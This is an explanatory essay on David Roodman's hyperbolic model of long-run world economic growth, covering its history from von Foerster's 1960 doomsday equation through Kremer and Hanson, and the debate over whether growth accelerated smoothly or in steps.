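# David Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory" and hyperbolic growth in AI forecasting

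## Hyperbolic growth and its study before Roodman

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) is an essay about how the world economy has grown over the past twelve thousand years and what that growth suggests for the future. Roodman wrote it as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It came out in June 2020 with a draft of the technical paper behind it, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The paper went up on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, still carrying its original date. Roodman fitted an equation to estimates, going back to 10,000 BCE, of gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. In the fitted equation, GWP goes to infinity, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman took this as a sign that the human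 system is unstable, not as a literal forecast.

Open Philanthropy funded causes as different as criminal justice reform, pandemic preparedness and AI safety, and to choose among them, it had to judge how different the future might be from the present. The usual economic forecast is that world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because world population growth is slowing and income per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman calls this an inside view, a forecast built on the details of the present case. He wanted to compare it with an outside view, a forecast based on the statistics of past cases. Growth had accelerated markedly at least twice before, with the rise of farming and then of industry, and hardly anyone saw either change coming. He thought AI was one of the developments that might permanently change the growth rate again.

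### The hyperbolic equation

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If the number of people carrying a virus doubles every week, the weekly increase keeps getting larger but the doubling time stays at one week. The world economy's doubling time has instead become much shorter. Annual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, to about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, whereas Roodman notes that the earliest doublings must have taken millennia.

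A short equation captures the pattern:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy (or of the population), s is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent B is the scale effect. When B is zero, the growth rate is always s, and growth is exponential. When B is above zero, the growth rate rises with size. This is hyperbolic growth, which Roodman calls superexponential, and its curve reaches infinity at a finite date, the explosion year.

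How far off that date lies depends only on B and on the current growth rate, g. A 1% rise in y raises g by about B%, so g itself grows at the rate B × g. Its reciprocal, 1/g, therefore shrinks at the rate B × g, and that fraction of 1/g is simply B. In other words, 1/g falls by the same fixed amount, B, every year. It reaches zero, and g reaches infinity, when

years left = 1 / (B × g)

The rule ignores decay and chance, both of which Roodman's full model includes. With his preferred estimate for GWP, B = 0.55, and an economy growing by 3.5% a year, 1/g is about 28.6 and falls by 0.55 a year, so about 52 years remain. The growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold, since 3.5 to the power 0.55 is roughly 2, and each doubling halves the time left.

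| Years from the start | Hyperbolic growth rate | Output, hyperbolic (start = 1) | Output, exponential at 3.5% (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 26 | 7% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 39 | 14% | 12 | 4 |
| 45 | 28% | 44 | 5 |
| 52 | infinite | infinite | 6 |

For the first quarter-century the two paths are not very far apart, and nearly all the drama comes in the last decade. (The fitted model's median date, 2047, arrives sooner than this rule implies because recent growth has been slower than the model predicts for an economy of this size.)

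### Why ideas speed growth up

The usual explanation for acceleration relies on ideas being what economists call nonrival. One person can use an idea without keeping others from using it, which isn't true of a drill bit or a farm plot. Thomas Jefferson, whom Roodman quotes, compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another, which doesn't dim the first.

Roodman shows the consequence with a toy economy that produces one unit of output a year from one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology. Over a generation, investment doubles the labour, capital and human capital, which doubles output, as building a second copy of the economy would. If research also doubles technology over the same generation, output doubles again, to four units a year, because everyone can use the new knowledge at the same time.

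The next generation has four times as much output to reinvest, so each input gains four units, compared with one in the first round, and rises from 2 to 6. Because every input triples, including technology, output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. A third round under the same rules would raise each input from 6 to 42 and output to 1,764. If technology stayed constant, output would grow only in proportion to the other inputs.

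Standard growth theory avoids this result by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, part of output is invested in new capital, and in later versions also in new skills, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates that are exogenous, meaning set outside the model. Doubling the number of machines without doubling the workforce or improving technology less than doubles output. If capital outgrows labour and technology, the savings available for new machines therefore grow more slowly than the number of machines wearing out. Capital growth slows to the pace set by labour and technology, and the economy settles into a steady state, growing at perhaps 3% a year.

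Roodman removed the asymmetry and made every input endogenous, so that each grows through reinvested output. Steady positive growth then essentially never happens, and the inputs either explode or decay. Roodman notes that others had reached this result before him. It also holds under quite pessimistic assumptions about research. In his equations, the exponent φ measures how the existing stock of technology affects the next advance, so that doubling the stock multiplies the new technology from a given research budget by 2^φ. American data for 1930 to 2015 imply a φ of about −3, so each doubling of technology cuts the yield of research to an eighth. In his illustrative model, a standstill remains unstable unless φ is below −9.

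This result is derived from equations, and two centuries of steady income growth in the United States don't fit it well. Roodman accepts that growth has been steady but objects that nobody has an equally natural theory to explain it. In the best candidate he finds, by the economist Charles Jones, steady growth ultimately comes from population growth. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching slowdown in income per person. It is therefore unclear whether steady growth is the rule or a pause in acceleration lasting a century or two.

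### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The hyperbolic equation entered the study of human history through population, for which estimates were easier to find than for output. In *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began with an imaginary population that has unlimited food and faces no hazards. Its fertility and mortality are fixed, so it grows exponentially. Models of real populations usually add crowding, which slows growth as numbers rise until the population levels off, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. *Doomsday* suggested that humans might do the opposite. Because people can communicate, they can form coalitions against natural hazards, and larger coalitions may be more effective, in which case the growth rate would rise with population.

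They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve to them. Their result corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne, given the same formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date of infinite population to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Their estimate of that date was 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years.

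That decimal does fall in the middle of November, but the exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was Heinz von Foerster's birthday. It is harder to tell how much else in the deadpan article was a joke. Von Foerster was a physicist who had trained as a magician, but even he mistook a joke about the article for a serious letter. Drawing on von Foerster's archive, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that he wrote a withering reply and learned of his mistake just before publication.

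Von Foerster's doomsday paper also had a serious point. He was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In MacEachern's reading, he thought that a species that could organise to overcome famine and disease had removed the external limits on its growth and would have to set its own. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, likewise takes the discussion at the end of the paper as proof that von Foerster never expected the doomsday. There, he and his co-authors propose a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population constant, which in 1960 would have meant roughly halving the birth rate. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

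The date has now passed. World population is about 8.3 billion (DeGeurin 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), up from roughly 3 billion when the paper appeared. The formula stayed fairly accurate for longer than its reputation suggests. For 1987, when the real population reached 5 billion, it gives about 4.7 billion. MacEachern, speaking to Gibbs, dates its failure to around 1993. The error then grew very fast. For 2022, when the real population reached 8 billion, the formula gives roughly 40 billion.

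### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues loosely explained their curve in terms of coalitions, and the economist Michael Kremer later gave it an economic mechanism. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) combined Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits population with the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that everyone can use the same invention. Under Malthus's assumption, a better plough or a new crop raises income per person only temporarily, because the population grows until income falls back near subsistence. Population therefore grows only as fast as technology allows. Technology in turn improves faster when there are more people, because more people come up with more inventions and everyone can use each one. Together, these two effects make the growth rate of population proportional to its level, which is the hyperbolic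 equation with B equal to 1.

Kremer tested the prediction on a population series that goes back a million years. For the data up to 1960, Roodman gives Kremer's estimate of B as 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, which is close to 1 but puts 1 right at the edge of the usual margin of error. A single rising curve could have many causes, so Kremer also compared societies that could not have shared technology. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth, as one would expect if larger populations invent more. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson extended this work from population to output.

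### The break in the trend

Kremer's estimate stops at 1960, shortly before the pattern ended. Roodman reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (Our World in Data, 2023) presents newer United Nations estimates, in which growth peaked at 2.3% in 1963 and is now 0.9%. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

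The doomsday formula stayed accurate for a quarter of a century after growth began to slow because population was growing faster in the 1960s than the formula implied. In 1968 the formula implied growth of only about 1.7% a year, so the real population ran slightly above the curve. But the formula's growth rate kept rising, passing 2.1% around 1980, while the actual rate kept falling. By the early 1990s the formula's population figure had caught up with the real one, and after that it was increasingly too high.

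Demographers call the underlying change the demographic transition. Before it, women had many children but many of those children died, so world population grew by only about 0.04% a year up to 1700. As health improved, deaths fell while births stayed high, and population surged in the twentieth century. Then births fell too. The worldwide average dropped by about half, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, as families made the cut that the peoplo-stat was supposed to achieve without needing one. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that advancing technology raised the demand for skills, so parents put more into each child's education and had fewer children.

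This breaks the feedback loop in Kremer's mechanism. More people still produce more ideas, and ideas still raise output, but more output no longer leads to more people. Roodman observes that output growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones, a process that cannot continue forever.

In a 2019 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander concluded more bluntly that the singularity, the moment of runaway growth that the old curve pointed to, "got cancelled" around 1960. Through most of history, extra output meant more food, which supported more people, some of whom became inventors. In the industrial age, more of the extra output went into machines such as tractors, which raise output but don't invent anything. Alexander thought AI might restore this feedback loop, since money could then buy more researchers in the form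 of software. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, later made the same reasoning central to a forecast.

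## Roodman's random growth model and its results

Kremer estimated B by regression, and Roodman thought the regression mishandled chance. For each pair of neighbouring dates, Kremer predicted the average growth rate from the population at the earlier date and treated the rest as random error that affected only that observation. In hyperbolic growth, however, a shock changes the size of the economy, and size sets the growth rate from then on. For example, the economy described earlier, growing at 3.5% a year with B = 0.55, is about 52 years from its explosion. A windfall that raises output by 10% overnight also raises the growth rate and shortens the time left to 49 years, while a 10% loss lengthens it to 55.

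This makes Kremer's method internally inconsistent. If the regression equation is right for five-year intervals, the errors over ten years must follow a different distribution, typically with more very high outcomes, because a shock in the first five years alters growth in the next five. Yet the regression assumes the same simple kind of error for every interval, whether it lasts a decade or several millennia.

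### A random equation with exact probabilities

Roodman's remedy was to let chance act at every instant:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term sY^(1+B) is growth from reinvested output, and dividing it by Y gives the hyperbolic growth rate, sY^B. The term δY adds growth or decay at a constant percentage rate. Roodman's estimates of δ are all negative, so in practice the term represents decay.

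The last term adds randomness through W, a Wiener process, which is a continuous random walk whose variance after t years equals t. σ sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes Y, and the new Y determines growth in the next instant. Because these steps accumulate, the same equation can describe growth over a second or a millennium.

Reinvestment and decay balance at one level of output, (−δ/s)^(1/B). An economy tends to grow above that level and shrink below it, though random shocks can push it across in either direction.

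Roodman chose the multiplier on the noise for mathematical convenience. It is Y^(1+B/2), the geometric mean of Y and Y^(1+B), the two quantities that appear in the growth terms. The choice makes sense once Y is replaced with a new variable, X = Y^(−B), which shrinks as the economy grows and reaches zero when output becomes infinite. Without decay or chance, X is proportional to 1/g, the reciprocal of the growth rate, so it falls by the same amount every year.

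It also simplifies the noise. A small change in Y moves X by B × Y^(−B−1) times as much, in the opposite direction. Multiplying that by σ × Y^(1+B/2) leaves σB × Y^(−B/2), which is σB√X. The whole equation becomes

dX = (bX + c) dt + σB√X dW

where b and c are constants that depend on s, B, δ and σ. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and the economists John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross later brought it into finance, where it describes interest rates. Most random equations have no exact solution. This one does, so given the value of X today, a formula gives the probability of every possible value at any later date.

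Roodman could therefore fit the model by maximum likelihood. For any choice of s, B, δ and σ, the formula gives the probability of each GWP figure, given the figure before it. The best estimates are the values that make the whole series most probable. The gaps between figures can be any length, which is useful because the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine.

The formula also needs a rule for what happens once X reaches zero. Roodman tried one version in which output stays infinite and another in which it comes back down, and the first fitted better every time. Peskir and Roodman later worked out the intermediate case in *Sticky Feller diffusions* (2023), in which a path lingers at zero before leaving, but the GWP estimates lie outside the range where that case applies.

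The drawback of this convenient form is that B governs both the trend and the noise. If growth accelerates with size, shocks must also get larger as a percentage of output, in proportion to Y^(B/2). Roodman warns that this may misstate how random economic history has been, and for recent decades it clearly does. His preferred estimates imply that a typical random movement in one year was about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019. In his annual figures since 1950, growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%.

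To measure how much more precise maximum likelihood is than Kremer's method, Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from the fitted equation, with a true B of 0.552, and kept only 36 values from each, spaced like the real record. Estimates of B by Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for maximum likelihood. For an economy growing at 3.5%, errors of up to 0.136 in either direction would put the explosion anywhere from 42 to 69 years away, while errors of up to 0.05 would put it 47 to 57 years away. Kremer's method also overestimated B by 0.019 on average, whereas maximum likelihood had almost no bias.

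As Roodman acknowledges, the test favoured maximum likelihood from the start because his own equation had generated the data. It shows how precise the estimates are if the equation is right, but not whether the equation is right.

### Four estimates from the GWP record

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. Two begin in 1 million BCE, when he puts GWP at $50 million, and two in 10,000 BCE, when he puts it at $1.6 billion. For each starting date, one version uses annual figures after 1950 and the other uses figures ten years apart.

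| Start of data | Figures after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) | Output at which growth and decay balance | Chance of never exploding, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9 years) | $77 million | 98% |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7 years) | $45 million | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14 years) | $1.2 billion | 15% |
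| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8 years) | $69 million | 1 in 6 billion |

Roodman mildly prefers the version that starts in 10,000 BCE and uses ten-year spacing, which gives the headline median of 2047. Starting there avoids applying one set of parameters to humans before and after the development of language, perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, which changed how ideas spread. The wider spacing reduces the effect of booms and recessions. After a boom, output is high and growth often slows for a while, so annual data can make it look as though larger economies grow more slowly. This would bias B downwards, and B does rise in both pairs when Roodman drops the annual figures.

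The standard error of eight years measures only the imprecision of the estimated median, assuming the equation is correct. Reasonable choices about which data to include move the median between 2041 and 2073. All four versions still favour acceleration. Roodman also fitted an alternative with s set to zero, which allows only exponential growth, and a statistical test rejected it decisively in every case.

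The preferred estimate of B also bears on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Under some simplifying assumptions about the other inputs, it corresponds to a φ of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. This is not clearly different from zero, the value at which existing technology neither helps nor hinders the next advance. The data covering twelve thousand years therefore show no clear sign of research becoming less productive, unlike the American data since 1930.

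Chance matters a lot early in these simulated histories. In simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, the median explosion year is 1527 CE. Of the twenty simulated paths Roodman plots, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. The real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such paths. This fit is good but less impressive than it sounds, because he chose the parameters to match the same series.

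In the preferred fit, the chance that an explosion never comes, starting from 2019, is about 10^-69. It is this small because output is about a million times the level at which growth and decay balance, and only an implausibly long run of bad shocks could bring it back down. The figure assumes that the fitted equation is right, and the chance that it is wrong is far greater than 1 in 10^69.

### Why the million-year fit expects extinction

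With annual data, the million-year series gives almost the opposite picture of the distant past. As of 1 million BCE, the model gives a 98% chance that our ancestors' economy would never take off, because output started at $50 million, below the $77 million at which growth and decay balance (see the table). Of 99 simulated histories, only one reached sustained growth and exploded within a quarter of a million years, while the rest never escaped decay.

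Roodman considers two explanations. One is that the model is roughly right and humanity has been very lucky. Only people in a history that took off could write papers about it, so they would find themselves in one however rare such histories are. The other is that the model is missing something important, and he thinks it surely is.

Roodman's model omits Malthus's mechanism, which helps a population recover after a famine or epidemic because the survivors have more land each. Modelling that takes at least two variables, population and income per person, but Roodman's equation has only total output. A small economy therefore grows slowly in the model, with no mechanism to help it recover. This probably makes the simulated economies too fragile.

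The same limitation affects his fits to other series. For world population since 10,000 BCE, B is 0.56, close to the GWP figure and about half the 1.03 that Kremer found in one of his regressions. The median explosion year is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman attributes the later date to the unexpected fall in birth rates.

The model fits income per person less well. Income per person was almost flat for millennia and then rose abruptly, so the estimated B is much higher, at 1.70. Simulated histories with that B typically explode before 6600 BCE, about eight thousand years before the industrial revolution.

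### Runs of errors in the same direction

Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted the industrial revolution. He fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from then to 1820. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated the exercise for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, whereas the four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

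A run of high percentiles is more troubling than a single result at or above the 95th, which a random model should produce one time in twenty. The forecast for 1870 starts from actual output in 1820 and uses parameters refitted to include it, so it already takes the earlier surge into account. If that surge had been luck, output in 1870 should have been as likely to fall below the median forecast as above it. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and independent of one another, and the chance of three in a row above the 90th somewhere among 14 dates would be only about 1%.

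Repeated errors in the same direction therefore suggest that persistent factors other than the size of the economy raised growth in the nineteenth century and have held it down in recent decades.

Roodman also found in a formal test that, in all four GWP fits, the percentile at one date helped predict the percentile at the next, which should not happen if the shocks are independent. The two fits with ten-year spacing did pass a separate test of whether the percentiles were evenly spread, but he cautions that this may be only because they contain so few observations (35 in the preferred fit).

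The recent shortfall matters most for the forecast. For an economy as large as the world's in 2019, the preferred equation predicts growth of about 7% a year. At that rate, the rule 1/(B × g) gives about 26 years, close to the median of 2047. But output in Roodman's series grew by only 2.9% in 2019, and at that rate the rule gives about 63 years. The median date is therefore so early largely because the model predicts faster growth than the world economy has had.

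### Roodman's reading of infinity

Output can't become infinite, so the equation must fail before the explosion year. Roodman takes his interpretation of the infinity from Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They regard the infinities in such models as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this view, a model produces an infinity when someone applies it beyond the conditions it suits, where something it could once safely ignore has become important.

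The equation ignores delay. It treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps, each spreading around the world instantly. That may be a fair approximation when the economy grows by 1% a year, but probably not when it grows by 1% an hour. Real inventions take time to adopt, and delays prevent infinities. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a related model of AI systems that improve AI software. Roodman doesn't find this very reassuring, because output could still become enormous. He considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen.

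Roodman's model also omits natural resources. To explore their effect, he returned to a simulated economy without randomness, in which technology, capital, population and human capital all grow through reinvested output. With a fixed stock of natural resources, this economy barely grows for a long time and then explodes around 1800. He then let the stock change, with resources renewing by 0.1% a year, as sunlight replenishes the biosphere, and production using them up in proportion to output.

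At first the economy is small, and resources renew faster than it depletes them. The growing stock of resources brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. But as output surges, so does depletion, and the stock collapses. Production in this economy requires every input, so output also falls to zero.

Roodman chose these numbers for illustration, so the simulation is not evidence that a collapse is coming. It also assumes that people keep using up resources at the same rate per unit of output even as the stock runs out, when in reality they might switch to other sources of energy or invest in repairing the damage. Roodman concludes only that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of the past without predicting infinite output, and that the infinities in simpler versions are therefore not a good enough reason to dismiss all models of this kind.

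The exploding and collapsing versions are both unstable. Even without randomness, small differences can decide the outcome. In the version with fixed resources, lowering the initial stocks of technology, capital and human capital by 0.3% makes the economy decay instead of explode. Roodman therefore reads the infinities as a sign that the human system tends to diverge from any steady path, whether upwards, downwards or in some complicated combination of the two.

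This conclusion assumes that growth still leads to faster growth, as it did in the past, but it doesn't require an explosion in 2047 or at any other time. The low growth of recent decades is the main reason in Roodman's own results to doubt that assumption.

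## Weak data and the dispute over smooth or stepwise acceleration

Official statistics record the recent slowdown in detail. For most of the preceding twelve thousand years, nobody measured the world's output or even counted its people, so Roodman had to calculate early GWP by multiplying estimates of world population by estimates of income per person.

### Where the early figures come from

Roodman followed Kremer in taking population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Income per person comes from the economist Angus Maddison, whose world estimates begin in 1 CE. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year. The starting GWP of $1.6 billion is that income multiplied by 4 million people.

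Many dates before 1500 have a population estimate but no income estimate. Roodman filled these gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population, but this assumption can be wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in his series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

Errors in early income per person matter less than errors in population. Maddison's income figure for 1500 is $566, only about 40% above the assumed starting level, so nearly all growth in output up to then came from population growth.

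The population figures are weak. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the Yale economist Timothy Guinnane examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at them and concluded that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. The evidence for Burma consisted of a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet the atlas gives Burmese populations back to 400 BCE. In the atlas, Afghanistan has half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and about a third of countries grow by the same percentage between 1 and 1000 CE.

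Roodman needs only the world total, in which independent errors for different countries would partly cancel out. But McEvedy and Jones gave many countries the same guessed growth rate, so an error in that rate would not cancel out across those countries. They also had a view of what the total should look like, and defended their figure for 1 CE by noting that it fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve".

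Other sources offer little independent confirmation. Published world population totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that their authors copied, adjusted or extended one another's figures. According to Guinnane, Maddison changed only 23% of the atlas's figures for 1000 CE. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman uses the same population figures for those years.

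### Roodman's error tests

Roodman took his uncertainty estimates from HYDE, a database of historical population and land use, which gives a possible error of ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% for 2000. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. He then refitted his preferred model twice, once with the figures lowered and once with them raised, by a factor of about 2.7 for 10,000 BCE, 2.1 for 1 CE and 1.3 for 1700.

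| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Old figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Old figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Neither change to the old figures makes much difference. Switching to a series by the economist Brad De Long matters more. De Long estimated early incomes from the link between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He then added a fourfold increase in output after 1800 to allow for better and more varied goods. Fitting the model to his series gives a lower B but a projected explosion nine years sooner, perhaps because of the recent growth he added.

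Ending Roodman's own series in 2000 instead of 2019 moves the median 16 years earlier, a larger shift than any of the changes to the ancient data produced.

However, Roodman's tests don't cover independent errors in individual figures, which matter most for deciding whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. The tests move all the old figures in the same direction, and by similar factors at neighbouring dates, so they barely change the ratios between neighbouring figures that determine growth rates. If the figure for 1 CE alone were half the true value, growth would look too slow before that date and too fast after it.

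### Acceleration before 1700

Everyone in this debate accepts that growth increased around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel asked whether that increase continued an older trend, as Kremer's theory of people and ideas implies, or was a one-off change. He fitted the hyperbolic equation only to population estimates up to 1700. The exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for exponential growth.

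The cut-off date is essential. As Garfinkel points out, if population had not grown before 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year, a fit to the whole record would give an exponent above zero, even though the only acceleration was a single jump. Roodman's rejection of exponential growth has the same limitation, because he compared hyperbolic growth with one constant rate for all of history, not with a rate that changes once or twice.

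Garfinkel's result does not show that early growth was exponential either. His range for the exponent excludes Kremer's value of 1 but nearly reaches the 0.56 that Roodman found for population. The result also depends on how he weighted the data. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was clearly above zero for most end dates, but mainly because of one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which includes the beginning of farming. The regression may also partly reflect an assumption made by McEvedy and Jones, who favoured steady growth when they had no evidence.

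In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a simpler test that compares growth over long periods. Between 1 and 1700 CE, growth was about fivefold. At the same rate, growth over the preceding 10,000 years would have been 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000-fold, turning four million people in 10,000 BCE into about 50 billion by 1 CE. Even very poor data can rule that out, so growth must have been much slower before 1 CE than after.

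Christiano acknowledged that the argument depends heavily on the figure for 1 CE. If that figure is too low and population only doubled between 1 and 1500 CE, the same calculation gives growth of 2^(10,000/1,500), or about 100-fold, over the earlier period, which he found far more plausible. He accepted that such an error could remove the evidence for acceleration between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The 75% range for 1 CE easily allows for an error of that size.

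Losing this evidence didn't change Christiano's overall view much. He still considered continuous acceleration with random shocks the simpler hypothesis, and thought the better data after 1500 supported it. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same.

In the same discussion, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above zero leads to an explosion. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question. But testing against zero still doesn't establish early acceleration, because Garfinkel's range for B up to 1700 also includes zero.

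Roodman also objected that nobody can properly compare rival models without first stating how their errors should behave. Any curve fits history perfectly if every gap between it and the data counts as error. If an S-curve predicted almost no growth after 1950, for example, its errors after that date would all be positive. This shows that the curve is wrong only if the modeller has assumed that errors are independent. Garfinkel accepted this criticism too, though he doubted that more careful statistics could reveal much from such poor data.

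Roodman's model specifies an error process, but runs of errors in the same direction show that it doesn't fit the data well. He conceded that growth may be best seen as episodic. He also put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are in the past.

### Evidence from radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate past populations without the atlas. They assume that more people leave more charcoal, bones and other remains, so they use the number of radiocarbon dates from a period as a rough measure of its population.

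*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to eight regions. The main upward shift came about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East, 6,400 years ago in Europe, 5,700 years ago in East Asia and 2,300 years ago in Australia. Each region's expansion came in five to ten waves of growth. The paper reports that growth rates rose with population during these expansions, as in Western countries during the industrial revolution.

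This supports the feedback in Kremer's theory but not a single smooth curve. It also suggests that both sides could be partly right, because local surges at different dates could add up to a world total that accelerates fairly smoothly.

Other archaeological studies report different patterns. *A model of long-term population growth* summarises three decades of research as showing long periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, interrupted by declines and by centuries or even millennia of little net change. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reports population cycles on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago that often coincided with changes in solar activity. If a varying climate drove these cycles, some shocks to growth lasted for centuries and affected the whole world, whereas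 Roodman's equation assumes a new, independent shock at every instant.

Radiocarbon counts also have errors. They depend on where archaeologists have dug, which is largely why Lima and colleagues used only eight of 17 regions. The researchers also smoothed the counts with a 200-year rolling average, which can itself create waves. Christiano doubted that such counts could track population growth when people were also changing how they lived and what they left behind.

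### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known stepwise model is in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which treats world output since 2 million BCE as a combination of economies, or modes, that each grow exponentially at their own rate. In the simplest version, total output is the sum of the modes. A faster mode starts out too small to notice and eventually overtakes the older one. Hanson preferred a version with an extra parameter for how abruptly each mode gives way to the next, which needs only three modes.

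| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

The change from hunting to farming is sharp in this fit, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. The change to industry is very gradual. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

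Hanson's curves missed the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But they have many more adjustable parameters, so they should fit better even if growth was continuous. Christiano made this argument about stepwise models in general. Hanson also didn't specify the kind of error process Roodman asked for.

The preferred version has fit the data poorly since its publication. In the model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when the growth rate is halfway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9%. The recent slowdown counts against this stepwise model as well as Roodman's.

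Roodman's more basic objection is that the model, read literally, implies that the industrial economy already existed in miniature among our ape-like ancestors 2 million years ago and took a long time to become visible. Hanson suggests another reading, in which a new mode becomes possible only once the economy has reached a certain size, density or level of technology. That would bring the model closer to Roodman's, because growth would still rise with size, but in steps.

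### The phase transition view

Garfinkel leaned towards a looser alternative, the phase transition view. On this view, the industrial revolution changed how growth works, because some barrier disappeared or a new feedback loop began. The view doesn't require steady exponential growth beforehand, and Garfinkel thought earlier growth had most likely been messy, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

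He found that most prominent economic historians favour some version of this view. Robert Allen, for example, argues that expanding trade made British wages unusually high while coal was unusually cheap, so labour-saving machines were worth developing there. Work in trade and manufacturing also encouraged literacy and numeracy. Together these conditions started a cycle of innovation that later spread to other countries.

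Britain's lead is hard to explain if growth depends mainly on population. China had about 30 times as many people and was similarly advanced, but historians typically think its technology barely progressed in the same period. In modern times, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, a difference that population cannot explain. If bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, other barriers could have held back every country before the industrial revolution. One possible barrier is energy, which came mostly from plants as food, fodder or firewood.

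Christiano thought that acceleration could have been smooth despite these objections. He regarded a gap of a few centuries between Britain and China as ordinary noise over ten thousand years, and he saw a good chance that China would have been growing and innovating rapidly again within 500 years. He also asked why so many barriers, from energy to education and law, should have fallen at about the same time. If they fell one by one, growth would have accelerated gradually. Garfinkel replied that historians often describe a chain reaction in which the fall of one barrier led to the fall of others, but admitted that these accounts never fully satisfied him. He considered the two views at least comparably plausible.

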